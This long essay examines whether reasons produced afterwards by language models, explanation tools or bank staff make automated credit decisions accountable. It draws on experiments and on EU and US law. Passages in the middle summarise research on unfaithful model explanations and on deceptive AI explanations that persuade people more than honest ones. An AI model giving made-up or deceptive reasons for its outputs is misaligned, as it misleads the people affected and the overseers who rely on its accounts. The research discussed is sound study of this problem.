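Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a language model has not explained a person's decision just because it predicts the choice and gives a plausible reason for it. The model could predict the choice from correlations and then make up a plausible reason. Wang suggests comparing the proposed explanation with the reasons a model writes when it is told only the outcome. If these are equally plausible, plausibility is no evidence that the proposed explanation identifies the cause.

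A bank or an auditor could adapt this by asking the model for a letter justifying the opposite decision on the same application. If a reader found both letters equally good, Anna could not learn from hers whether the bank should have refused her. This comparison would measure for language models roughly what Zhou and Joachims measured for statistics.

### Whether a stated reason affects the choice

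Some reasons contain a claim that anyone can test. If a letter says that the bank refused Anna because her file contained no proof of income, she can test it by adding the proof and applying again.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), Rastogi had small open models read short profiles of several people or films, choose one in answer to a question, and then say which candidate they had ruled out and what was missing from its profile. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death and asked again. The model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original choice.

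| Run | Only the missing fact moved the choice | Only the irrelevant sentence did |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 |
| The first three models, six options | 32 | 15 |

The 25 to 7 ratio in the top row is the study's odds ratio of 3.57, which remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The effects in the other two rows were in the same direction but were not significant after the correction. Too few choices changed among the other models for the experiment to show whether the effect is absent there or just hard to detect.

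This is some evidence that stated reasons are not always empty, but it has two weaknesses. The missing facts usually read more naturally in the profile than the irrelevant sentences did, and in the third of cases where the two were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Where the sentence was added also mattered. In the run with six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had rejected than to one it had not mentioned (36 cases to 9). The rejected candidate was probably the runner-up, so almost any change might move it into first place.

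Supplying the missing fact also made no difference in most cases, since only 25 of about 380 are in the top row. This doesn't prove that the other reasons were false, because a candidate can have more than one fault. Anna's application might fail for another reason once she has proved her income. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

In a pilot, about 32% of the model's specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing information. An applicant like Anna can catch such an error by reading her own file, but she has no similar way to check a letter that calls her income "modest".

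### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that its explanation draws on what caused its answer. Eftekharizadeh tried this with the expert's false opinion. In one model, a pattern of internal activity revealed almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and altering that pattern changed what the model was likely to write in its explanation. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the explanation used the expert's opinion, because altering a meaningless pattern, derived by the same procedure from scrambled labels, produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

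Most of the change therefore seems to have come from disturbing the model in any way. A fourth model passed this kind of check on one measure, though the alterations being compared were not equally strong. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a causal link is "not established", though his methods may have missed one.

Another approach is to train models to describe themselves correctly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first tested a model to establish what the correct descriptions were. In one kind of test, they gave it a question with a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict such results. A model with this skill could in principle tell Anna whether the bank would have approved her without the postcode, and rerunning the case without it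 would test that claim.

Training helped considerably. One task was to describe which inputs activate a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement with reference descriptions, a trained copy of the model scored 76, while a method that used the model without any training scored 40. A different model of the same size scored 70 after the same training, and one almost nine times larger scored 64 to 74. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, scored 77, so the advantage over other models seems to come from having similar internals and not from self-knowledge in any strict sense.

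Li and colleagues did not test loan decisions, and most of their tests concerned parts of the model that an applicant would never ask about. Their method needed tens of thousands of examples, each with an answer from an actual test. A bank using it would have to run such tests on its own system, and the bank would choose which factors to test. If it left postcodes out of the training examples, the model might explain the influence of income and debt accurately but never learn to mention where Anna lives.

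## What a cheap reason is worth to the person who receives it

Anna's letter may come from an employee with a statistic, an explanation tool or a language model. In each case she has to decide what it tells her about the bank. One argument that it tells her very little, and that such letters cannot make the bank accountable, has three premises:

1. An account of a decision supports accountability only if it can count against the decision-maker.
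2. A reason that is available for proper and improper decisions alike barely helps to tell them apart.
3. The people who receive such reasons cannot make up the difference by judging them well.

If all three are true, explanations alone do not secure accountability.

In Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum passes judgement on an account, so the account must be able to count against whoever gives it. A company that shows its auditors only the invoices it has chosen has not submitted to an audit. The public seems to expect the same of explanations. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw explanations as a way to detect errors and expose discrimination in the screening of job applications. Babic and colleagues add that giving a patient a morally sensible account of why he was refused care is also valuable as a way of respecting him, even if he can do nothing with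 it. But a bank could show Anna this respect without being accountable to anyone.

### What the existence of a reason reveals

Bayes' rule quantifies the second premise. A person's odds after seeing some evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other.

This illustration uses Zhou and Joachims' results but is not from their paper. Suppose Daniel thinks the county is equally likely to use the original system or the racist one, and he learns only that a usable reason supports his rating. Such reasons existed for 91.49% of the original system's ratings and 88.17% of the racist system's. The likelihood ratio is 0.9149/0.8817 = 1.04, so his even odds become 1.04 to 1, and the probability that the county uses the original system rises from 50% to about 51%. If he compared the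 racist system with the oracle, which is always right, the probability that the county uses the oracle would also be about 51%.

He could learn more by running the whole search himself, as the other rows show.

| What Daniel finds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the original system |
|---|---|---|
| A usable reason supports his rating | 1.04 | 51% |
| Usable reasons support either rating | 1.00 | 50% |
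| They support only his rating | 1.17 | 54% |
| They support only the opposite rating | 0.72 | 42% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the county has no usable reason to give. This is some support for requiring reasons, but the county seldom lacks one, and an honest county would lack one almost as often. Because the evidence is so weak, an auditor who checked one defendant after another for a usable reason would need about 500, on average, to go from even odds to 95% confidence that the county uses the original system. She would also have to know both systems' percentages in advance.

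### What the content of a reason adds

Because Daniel and Anna can read the reason, they learn more than that it exists. The letter may contain a factual error, which they can often find by checking their own records. The sender may also admit to something unlawful or give a ground that nobody would accept. In these cases the letter is evidence against its sender, so a duty to give reasons does catch careless and brazen decision-makers.

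A true and respectable reason can also be informative if it is rarely available for an improper refusal. Suppose that 40% of the people a bank properly refuses have missed a mortgage payment, but only 5% of those it improperly refuses have. If the bank cites a missed payment whenever there is one, the likelihood ratio is 8, and a 50% probability that the refusal was proper rises to 89%. If the bank instead cites two job changes, which 50% of the first group and 45% of the second have had, the probability rises only to 53%. Anna might find the two letters equally convincing, because she can't tell from either one how often the bank could have given the same reason for an improper refusal. A regulator with access to the bank's files could estimate that.

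If Anna is shrewd, she might also ask why the bank chose this reason. If she assumes it sent the most persuasive one it could find, a weak reason suggests that it had nothing better. But that inference depends on whether she knows what a strong reason would look like in her case, and whether the bank looked for one.

### Whether people can tell good explanations from bad ones

Zhou and Joachims assumed that a simple, verifiable and relevant reason would satisfy the person who received it. Some experiments suggest that people accept less. A *placebic* explanation has the form of an explanation but no useful content, such as "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval." According to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people had more trust in a system that recommended healthy choices when it gave a reason, and a placebic reason had the same effect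 as a real one. In another experiment, placebic explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier.

The results are mixed, however. In another experiment, users' confidence differed depending on whether the explanation was meaningful or meaningless. In two others, placebic explanations made people more trusting or less suspicious of bias only if they believed a human had produced the explanation or the decision. If that holds for loans, a bank might benefit from having an employee sign the letter.

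Real explanations can also increase trust more than they increase understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) measured the trust of 213 people in an optimisation tool that gave explanations as pictures, rules or sentences. Trust rose with all three formats, and the differences between them were not significant. Scores for understanding and predictability did not rise as consistently. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that participants accepted even a less accurate system more readily if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it.

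*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations led people to accept an AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong, without improving the joint performance of people and AI. The added trust can do harm only when the advice is bad. The paper also cites work by Kim and colleagues on language models, in which explanations could increase reliance and make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. That reluctance matters for accountability, because a forum is supposed to ask questions.

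Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested explanations that were meant to mislead. In the study, 1,192 Americans each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them whether each statement was true, and they could revise their ratings. About half of this feedback was deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

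A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The label accounted for about 70% of the total shift, but the reason still made a clear difference. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Part of the gap may arise because honest feedback often agreed with what people already believed, so they had less reason to change their ratings.

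Careful thinkers had no detectable protection against deceptive explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading one. Participants believed false headlines less when the reason did not logically support the label, so they paid some attention to the argument. That would not help Anna much, because the statistic about job changes is true and supports a refusal.

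The headlines are probably a better guide than the trivia, because one of the paper's trivia examples treats as deceptive the correct explanation that an aircraft's black box is painted bright orange.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to Anna's situation. The researchers trained two loan models to be biased against women. One model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, with women's colleges standing in for gender much as Anna's postcode could stand in for race. Participants saw the model's prediction for each borrower and judged whether the borrower would repay on time. Some also saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction.

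The charts helped people notice the bias when they listed gender, but not when they listed the university. With both models, the charts made people agree more with the biased predictions, whether or not they had noticed the unfairness. These charts accurately named the feature that carried the bias, and a letter about Anna's job changes would give its reader even less information.

When Goyal and colleagues told people outright that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women, people recognised the unfairness more often and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. A bank would have to know these facts about its own model before it could disclose them, and it would be reluctant to put them in a refusal letter.

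### Evidence that people are harder to fool

Other experiments are more encouraging. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared a good, a middling and a very bad classifier. Explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of them, and an explanation that poorly matched the middling classifier lowered trust in it. People distrusted the very bad classifier whatever explanation they saw. But they could see its mistakes because they were labelling the same material themselves, whereas Anna cannot see whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

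People also do better when they get more than one side's reasons. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions after seeing a language model's guess. When the guess was wrong, those who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than the others. This result was exploratory and needs repeating. People also didn't always catch the model's errors unaided. In 20 of the 72 conversations in which someone overcame a wrong guess, the model had generated an argument for the right answer despite its earlier guess. Kim and colleagues found that citing sources can also help people reject wrong answers. Anna's letter contains neither the case for approving her nor a source for what the model did.

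Communities can be harder to satisfy with an explanation than individuals. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) describes SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to look for fraud and flagged entire neighbourhoods. The government could have explained how it selected them, but the public objected to treating everyone as a potential suspect. People didn't need to understand the model to reach that judgement. Judging whether a particular decision was fair is harder, and de Bruijn and colleagues think most people lack the expertise to do it from an explanation.

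None of these experiments put participants in the position of someone who has just been refused by a bank and is looking for a mistake. Such a person may be much more suspicious than a paid volunteer rating headlines, so the experiments don't show that Anna will believe her letter. But the third premise requires only that she cannot tell from a true and sensible letter whether the stated reason had anything to do with the refusal, and nothing in these results suggests that she can.

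### Reasons as commitments

A defender of reason-giving could accept all this and reply that even a reason the bank invented for the occasion limits what it can do next. If the bank tells Anna that it refuses anyone who spends over 40% of their income on debt, it cannot approve someone at 45% without explaining the difference. After thousands of letters, it would have built up a body of rules that it had to follow, much as courts have to follow precedent. Babic and colleagues make a related point when they call justification a check on power. Even decision-makers who invent a justification have to state it, and others can then scrutinise it.

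This works for reasons that state a rule, but a claim about averages, like those in the county's letters, leaves the bank free to approve the next ten people who changed jobs twice. A language model's explanation that an income is "modest" commits the bank to even less. A bank that can choose how to phrase its reasons will presumably learn to avoid stating rules.

Someone also has to see the exceptions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites a finding that people are largely sensitive to whether a language model's answers are consistent, and less so to whether they are correct, so people might be quite good at noticing exceptions. But an applicant at 45% whom the model approves has no reason to complain. If the bank writes letters only to people it refuses, it can cite the debt rule whenever the rule fits, and its letters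 will never contradict one another.

### A good reason, whatever the cause

Another reply is that Anna shouldn't care what caused the refusal if there was a good reason for it. Babic and colleagues defend this justifiability view with the example of Tom, who needs a kidney and is low in the queue. He needs a justification based on how urgent his case is, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live with it, compared with the other patients. A list of model weights would not tell him whether he belongs that low in the queue.

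They also argue that trust does not require understanding. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because trials support its use and regulators have approved it, even though researchers still do not fully know how it works. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. If an organ-allocation program was fair and simple except that it reduced the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car by a tenth, people who understood it perfectly would trust it less.

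The view is persuasive on whether a decision should stand. If Anna could not have repaid the loan, lending to her would have been a mistake, even if the model refused her for a bad reason. But a court can uphold the refusal and still want to know whether the bank used postcodes to keep out people of her race. Likewise, people would want to know that the red sports car was a cause, even when the result in a particular case looks right.

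Babic and colleagues also ask much more of a justification than an easily produced reason can provide. In one of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the hospital was failing to recognise illness in Black patients. To find out, someone has to look at many patients and at how the system assessed them.

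They then imagine that the hospital responds by switching to the poorest patients, which evens out the totals. They still find this objectionable unless the hospital admits the switch and justifies it. A bank that searches for a convenient reason in each case switches its rationale with every letter. The justifiability view, applied consistently, therefore doesn't support such letters, and Babic and colleagues say that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. They disagree with defenders of explanation mostly about what to tell Tom, and that disagreement doesn't entitle the bank to give Anna any reason that fits.

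### A different result next time

Many applicants care less about the bank's accountability than about getting a loan. For them, the most useful explanation identifies what would change the answer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), on software that matches patients to clinical trials, includes this in its definition of an accountable decision-maker. Along with the decision, the decision-maker must supply the assumptions behind it, a record of how it followed from the inputs, and at least one condition that would reverse it. A logic program derives all of these, so anyone with access can change a condition and run the case again.

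Such a statement can be used against whoever gave it. If the bank tells Anna that €5,000 more income would have been enough, and she reapplies with €5,000 more and nothing else changed, the bank has to explain a second refusal. This answers the argument better than it may seem to, because it satisfies the first premise without requiring Anna to understand the model.

A rejected applicant can test whether the advice in her letter works, but good advice can come from a discriminatory system. Suppose that a model approves men who earn at least €28,000 and women who earn at least €33,000. A woman on €28,000 learns that she needs €5,000 more, finds a better job and gets the loan. The explanation was true, she confirmed it, and it helped her. But she still had to earn €5,000 more than a man, and she could not have learned that from the letter or from getting the loan.

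### Who gets the blame

Such advice may also suggest that the refusal was Anna's own doing. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can draw blame away from a system's developers. A system that gives reasons may seem to act on them, so people may treat it as an agent and blame it. The explanations may also give the people subject to a decision a false impression of control, so that others hold them responsible for a bad result. Developers could exploit both effects to make scapegoats of the system and the people it makes decisions about.

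Three of the same researchers then tested part of this claim in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The system either gave no explanation or gave one of two reasons, that Taylor lacked experience or that she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company that used it deserved.

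In Lima and colleagues' first study, an ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much blame participants assigned to any party they were asked about, so the study does not support the idea that systems that explain themselves attract blame. It had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. An earlier experiment by other researchers found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. Lima and colleagues did not ask how much blame Taylor, the applicant, deserved, so they did not test whether explanations make scapegoats of applicants.

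The openly sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system. The version people read accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the company. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital's AI system that had given a woman with heart attack symptoms low priority. A sexist explanation again increased blame for the developer, though by less.

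These results also indicate how an easily produced reason can benefit the company that gives it. If a system rejects Taylor because she is a woman and the company writes that she lacks experience, readers will presumably blame the company and the developer as they would after an ordinary rejection. By leaving out the real reason, the company avoids the anger it would have caused, without having to shift blame to the machine.

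### Human officials

People have always given reasons that did not drive their decisions, as the choice-blindness experiments showed, and judges may do so too. Courts accept judges' written opinions anyway, but it may be fair to demand more from a bank's model. An auditor can rerun Anna's application with a different postcode, whereas nobody can rerun a judge's decision, so the model is in one respect easier to hold to account.

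The comparison is fair, but it supports the argument that reasons that are easy to produce are worth little at least as much as it weakens it. A judge faces other checks besides having to write an opinion. She hears both sides, usually in public, and the losing party can appeal. Babic and colleagues suggest that having to write an opinion makes her stop and think, which may also improve her decision. A letter that a program writes after the model has refused Anna comes too late to improve the decision. And a judge has to spend time on every opinion, which limits how many alternatives she can try, while a bank can generate twenty letters and send the best one.

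Evidence of human bias has also come from testing decisions. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers were more likely to invite applicants to an interview if they had white-sounding names than if they had African-American-sounding names and otherwise identical résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not need to know how any employer would have explained its choices. The same kind of test works on a model and is cheaper to run.

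But a test of many decisions cannot replace an explanation of one. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out that evidence about a system's overall performance cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular decision. The experiment with names revealed discrimination among employers as a group, but a real applicant rejected by one of them would have to find out what happened in her own case to know whether her name was the reason.

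## What the law does about reasons invented afterwards

In its letter, the bank wrongly gives Anna's job changes as the reason it refused her, although the statistic it cites is true. A law can prevent such a letter only if it requires the bank to give a reason, requires that reason to be the actual one, and lets somebody check. As of October 2026, laws on automated decisions in the European Union and the United States often require a reason, and the strongest require the true one, but they do much less to let anyone check it. American courts have also dealt with invented reasons for decades in two older fields, the review of government agencies and jury selection.

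### Data protection law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank, for example, can make such a decision about a customer only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. If the bank relies on contract or consent, the customer can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if she asks for it, and the bank normally has a month to answer.

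Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase meant an account of the individual decision or only a general outline of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in a case about an Austrian customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information, or at the very least by not justifying why it couldn't. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

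Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025), a person in CK's position can require the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a German commentary, adds that general principles, a complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step are not enough. The explanation has to address the individual case, which can include saying how different data would have changed the result.

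The words "actually applied" rule out the letter about Anna's job changes, because her job history was not on the form and the model cannot have applied any principle to it. But the judgment requires only that an explanation be true, and sets no rule about when it must be written. The bank can therefore run an explanation tool after Anna complains and send her the output, as long as the output correctly describes how the model used her data.

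The law is less clear about what the bank may leave out. The bank might tell Anna only that €10,000 more income would have been enough. A court would probably find that inadequate, because the procedure also used her postcode. The bank could respond by listing every input, including the postcode. That would be more complete, but it wouldn't show Anna how much the postcode counted against her or whether it stood in for race.

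The judgment is more helpful on secrecy. Companies often refuse to describe their models because competitors might copy them. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's summary, explains that a company claiming a trade secret must now disclose it to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. This is better than letting the company judge its own claim, because at least one outsider sees the disputed material.

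Deciding how much of a secret to disclose doesn't test whether an explanation is accurate, though. An official could read the bank's documents, decide that Anna may see half of them, and never find out whether they describe the model that refused her. *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), which advised the court before it ruled in CK's case, lists among the issues whether the information was accurate and consistent with CK's rating. To test that for Anna, somebody would have to rerun her application with a different postcode. A data protection authority has the legal power to demand access to the system, but a refused applicant depends on the authority having the time and expertise to use it.

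The right also applies in this form only to solely automated decisions. A bank can't avoid it simply by having an employee copy the score into a letter. Arthur Cox notes that under an earlier CJEU ruling, SCHUFA, producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. But if a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, and the officer can easily rationalise it by naming any of that other evidence as the reason.

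### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such mixed decisions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. It lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation took "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment and parts of criminal justice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

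If a loan officer refused Anna after reading a score, the bank would have to tell her what part the score played. This could reveal that a letter citing only the officer's own concerns had left out the score's role. But Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied", and a bank could argue that the main elements of a decision are the reasons that support it, whether or not those reasons influenced the decision.

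BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the CJEU's reading of the GDPR also applies to Article 86 of the AI Act. Both laws require "meaningful" information or explanations, and both give people further rights that they can use only if they know what happened. On this view, an explanation under Article 86 must let a person recognise a possible breach of the Act and complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The argument is sensible, but it is a campaigner's reading, and BEUC asks for official guidelines because it fears the right could otherwise become a formality. AlgoSoc also expects Article 86 to have a limited effect, partly because the GDPR right overshadows it.

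In practice nobody can rely on Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act shortly before that date, did not postpone it. The regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the draft law, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 may be in application without having any practical effect. The final law changed how the dates are set, but Article 86 still applies before the classification rules do.

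Some systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, for high-risk systems already on the market when the classification rules begin, the Act covers operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. If a software company first sold a credit-scoring system in November 2027, a bank that used it unchanged in 2032 would, on the wording of the article, owe no explanation under Article 86. According to the preamble, the exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so another bank could buy the system in 2029 and be in the same position. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The GDPR still applies to all these systems, but only where the decision is solely automated.

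The Omnibus does make checking slightly easier. Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the market surveillance authority for documents about a system, and the authority must obtain them from the bank if necessary. The law also extends an existing permission to organisations that use AI, so they can process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. A bank can therefore add race to its records and test its own model, as outsiders could in the recidivism study, but the permission gives Anna no right to the results.

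### Refused credit in the United States

American credit law is older and in some ways stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot merely say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low. This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the law doesn't have the GDPR's gap.

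The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it considered or scored. When a scoring system makes the decision, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If Anna's bank were American, it would therefore have to name her postcode. This rule deals with selective explanation better than anything in the EU texts, because leaving out the awkward factor is itself a breach.

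The commentary allows more than one method of finding the principal reasons, so the lender still has some choice. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or it may compare her with applicants who passed or only just passed. In the earlier invented example, Anna fell 15 points below the average for all applicants on her postcode and 10 points below on income, so the postcode comes first. If applicants who only just passed averaged 42 points for income and −12 for the postcode, Anna's scores of 30 for income and −20 for the postcode would be 12 and 8 points short, and income would come first.

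With two factors the order hardly matters, because the notice can list both. The commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so the choice of method matters more for a model with fifty inputs. These methods also assume a scorecard whose points are added together. In a model where the effect of income depends on the postcode, neither factor has a score of its own to compare, so the lender has to rely on SHAP or a similar tool and choose its settings.

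The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that the duty has no exception for black boxes. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarised it, a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify them accurately, which in effect means that the lender cannot lawfully use such a model for refusals. The CFPB warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders cannot pick reasons from the checklist in its sample forms when none of them accurately describes the real one.

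The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the bureau's grounds were general. Guidance that went beyond the law should not stand, and lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce the burden of compliance. A circular cannot change the statute or the regulation, so the withdrawal did not make it legal to invent reasons, and a lender that sent Anna the letter about her job changes would still break the law. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's own statement that complexity is no excuse, and lenders may reasonably take it as a sign that the bureau will look less closely.

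An applicant who suspects that the stated reason is false can sue and obtain the lender's documents through the lawsuit, but a notice that lists "income" gives her little cause for suspicion. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so even a notice that listed "postcode" would not show whether the model had learned something about local house prices or about race.

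### Holding an agency to the grounds it gave

None of these duties requires the decision-maker to form its reason by a particular time. American administrative law does. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was supervising the reorganisation of a utility company whose managers had bought shares while it was under way. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, because it believed that earlier court decisions on the duties of company managers forbade it. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid the exchange. The SEC's lawyers offered other grounds in court, but the justices would not uphold the order on them.

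The agency was then free to decide again. It reached the same result, this time based on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. The rule therefore guarantees that somebody with authority has adopted the reason, but not that rejecting a bad reason will change the outcome. In 2020 the Court applied the rule to the government's attempt to end protection from deportation for people who had come to the United States as children. It refused to consider new reasons from a memorandum that the government wrote nine months after its decision. The agency could expand on its original reasons or make a new decision for new reasons, but it could not use new reasons to justify the old one.

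*Chenery* binds federal agencies and does not apply to Anna's bank, so it is only an analogy here. If lawmakers created a similar rule for automated decisions, the bank would have to defend its refusal using the reason it recorded at the time. That would exclude the job changes, which an employee found a week later. It would also stop the bank from waiting for a complaint and then choosing the reason that best answers it.

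The rule would be less effective against a language model, which can write a reason in the same second as its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 made both of its opposite remarks about the janitor's income before the verdict, so both would have satisfied a rule about timing. Before it acts, an agency has to collect evidence and often has to publish a proposal and answer comments, so a false record takes far more work for an agency to produce than for a program.

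*Chenery* also assumes that the stated ground was the real one. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare case in which the Supreme Court refused to assume this. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. He gave this reason when he made the decision, and the Court accepted that the evidence before him could have supported his choice. But internal records showed that he had begun pursuing the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights concerned him. His staff first asked other officials, including some who dealt with immigration, to request the data. The Justice Department made its request only after Ross's department had approached it.

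The Court concluded that the reason was contrived and sent the decision back. Accepting such a reason, it argued, would defeat the purpose of requiring one. It also kept the ruling narrow. Judges normally don't investigate an official's motives without a strong showing of bad faith, and an agency may have unstated reasons besides the stated one. In this case, however, the stated reason did not match what the documents showed about the decision.

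For a bank, the equivalent of those documents would be records of how it produced its explanation. They might include the number of times it ran the tool, the candidate reasons it discarded, or an instruction to a language model to cite only standard financial factors. A court that saw twenty draft letters for one refusal would have good reason to be suspicious. The challengers in the census case obtained emails that officials had written without expecting to hand them over, but a bank that expects litigation may keep no drafts. No general rule in the EU or American texts discussed here requires it to keep them.

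The analogy also fails on motive. Ross had an aim before he had a reason, and the Court could infer that aim from what he did. A scoring model has no such aim, and the employee who writes to Anna may sincerely believe the letter. It is more useful to ask whether the model's result would have been different without the postcode, which a court can have someone test directly.

### Neutral reasons for removing jurors

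Jury selection is perhaps the closest legal parallel to Anna's letter, because it concerns quick decisions about individuals for which a respectable reason is nearly always available. Before an American trial, each side can remove a limited number of potential jurors without saying why, which lawyers call a peremptory strike. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had removed all four Black people from the pool, and an all-white jury convicted a Black defendant. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not remove jurors because of their race, and it laid down three steps for deciding whether they had:

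1. The defendant points to facts that suggest discrimination.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
3. The judge decides whether the strike was in fact discriminatory.

*Purkett v. Elem* (1995) shows how little the second step requires. A Missouri prosecutor said he had removed a Black man from the jury because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. A federal appeals court rejected this explanation because it had no bearing on the man's ability to serve as a juror. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a reason given at the second step does not have to be persuasive or even plausible, as long as it is not based on race. The judge can still disbelieve a silly reason at the third step, but the burden of proving discrimination stays with the defendant throughout.

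Even under Zhou and Joachims's stricter template, usable reasons remained for either rating in most cases, so requiring only a neutral reason would rule out almost no decisions. A regulator that checked only whether refusal letters avoided citing race or sex would be stopping at the second step of *Batson*.

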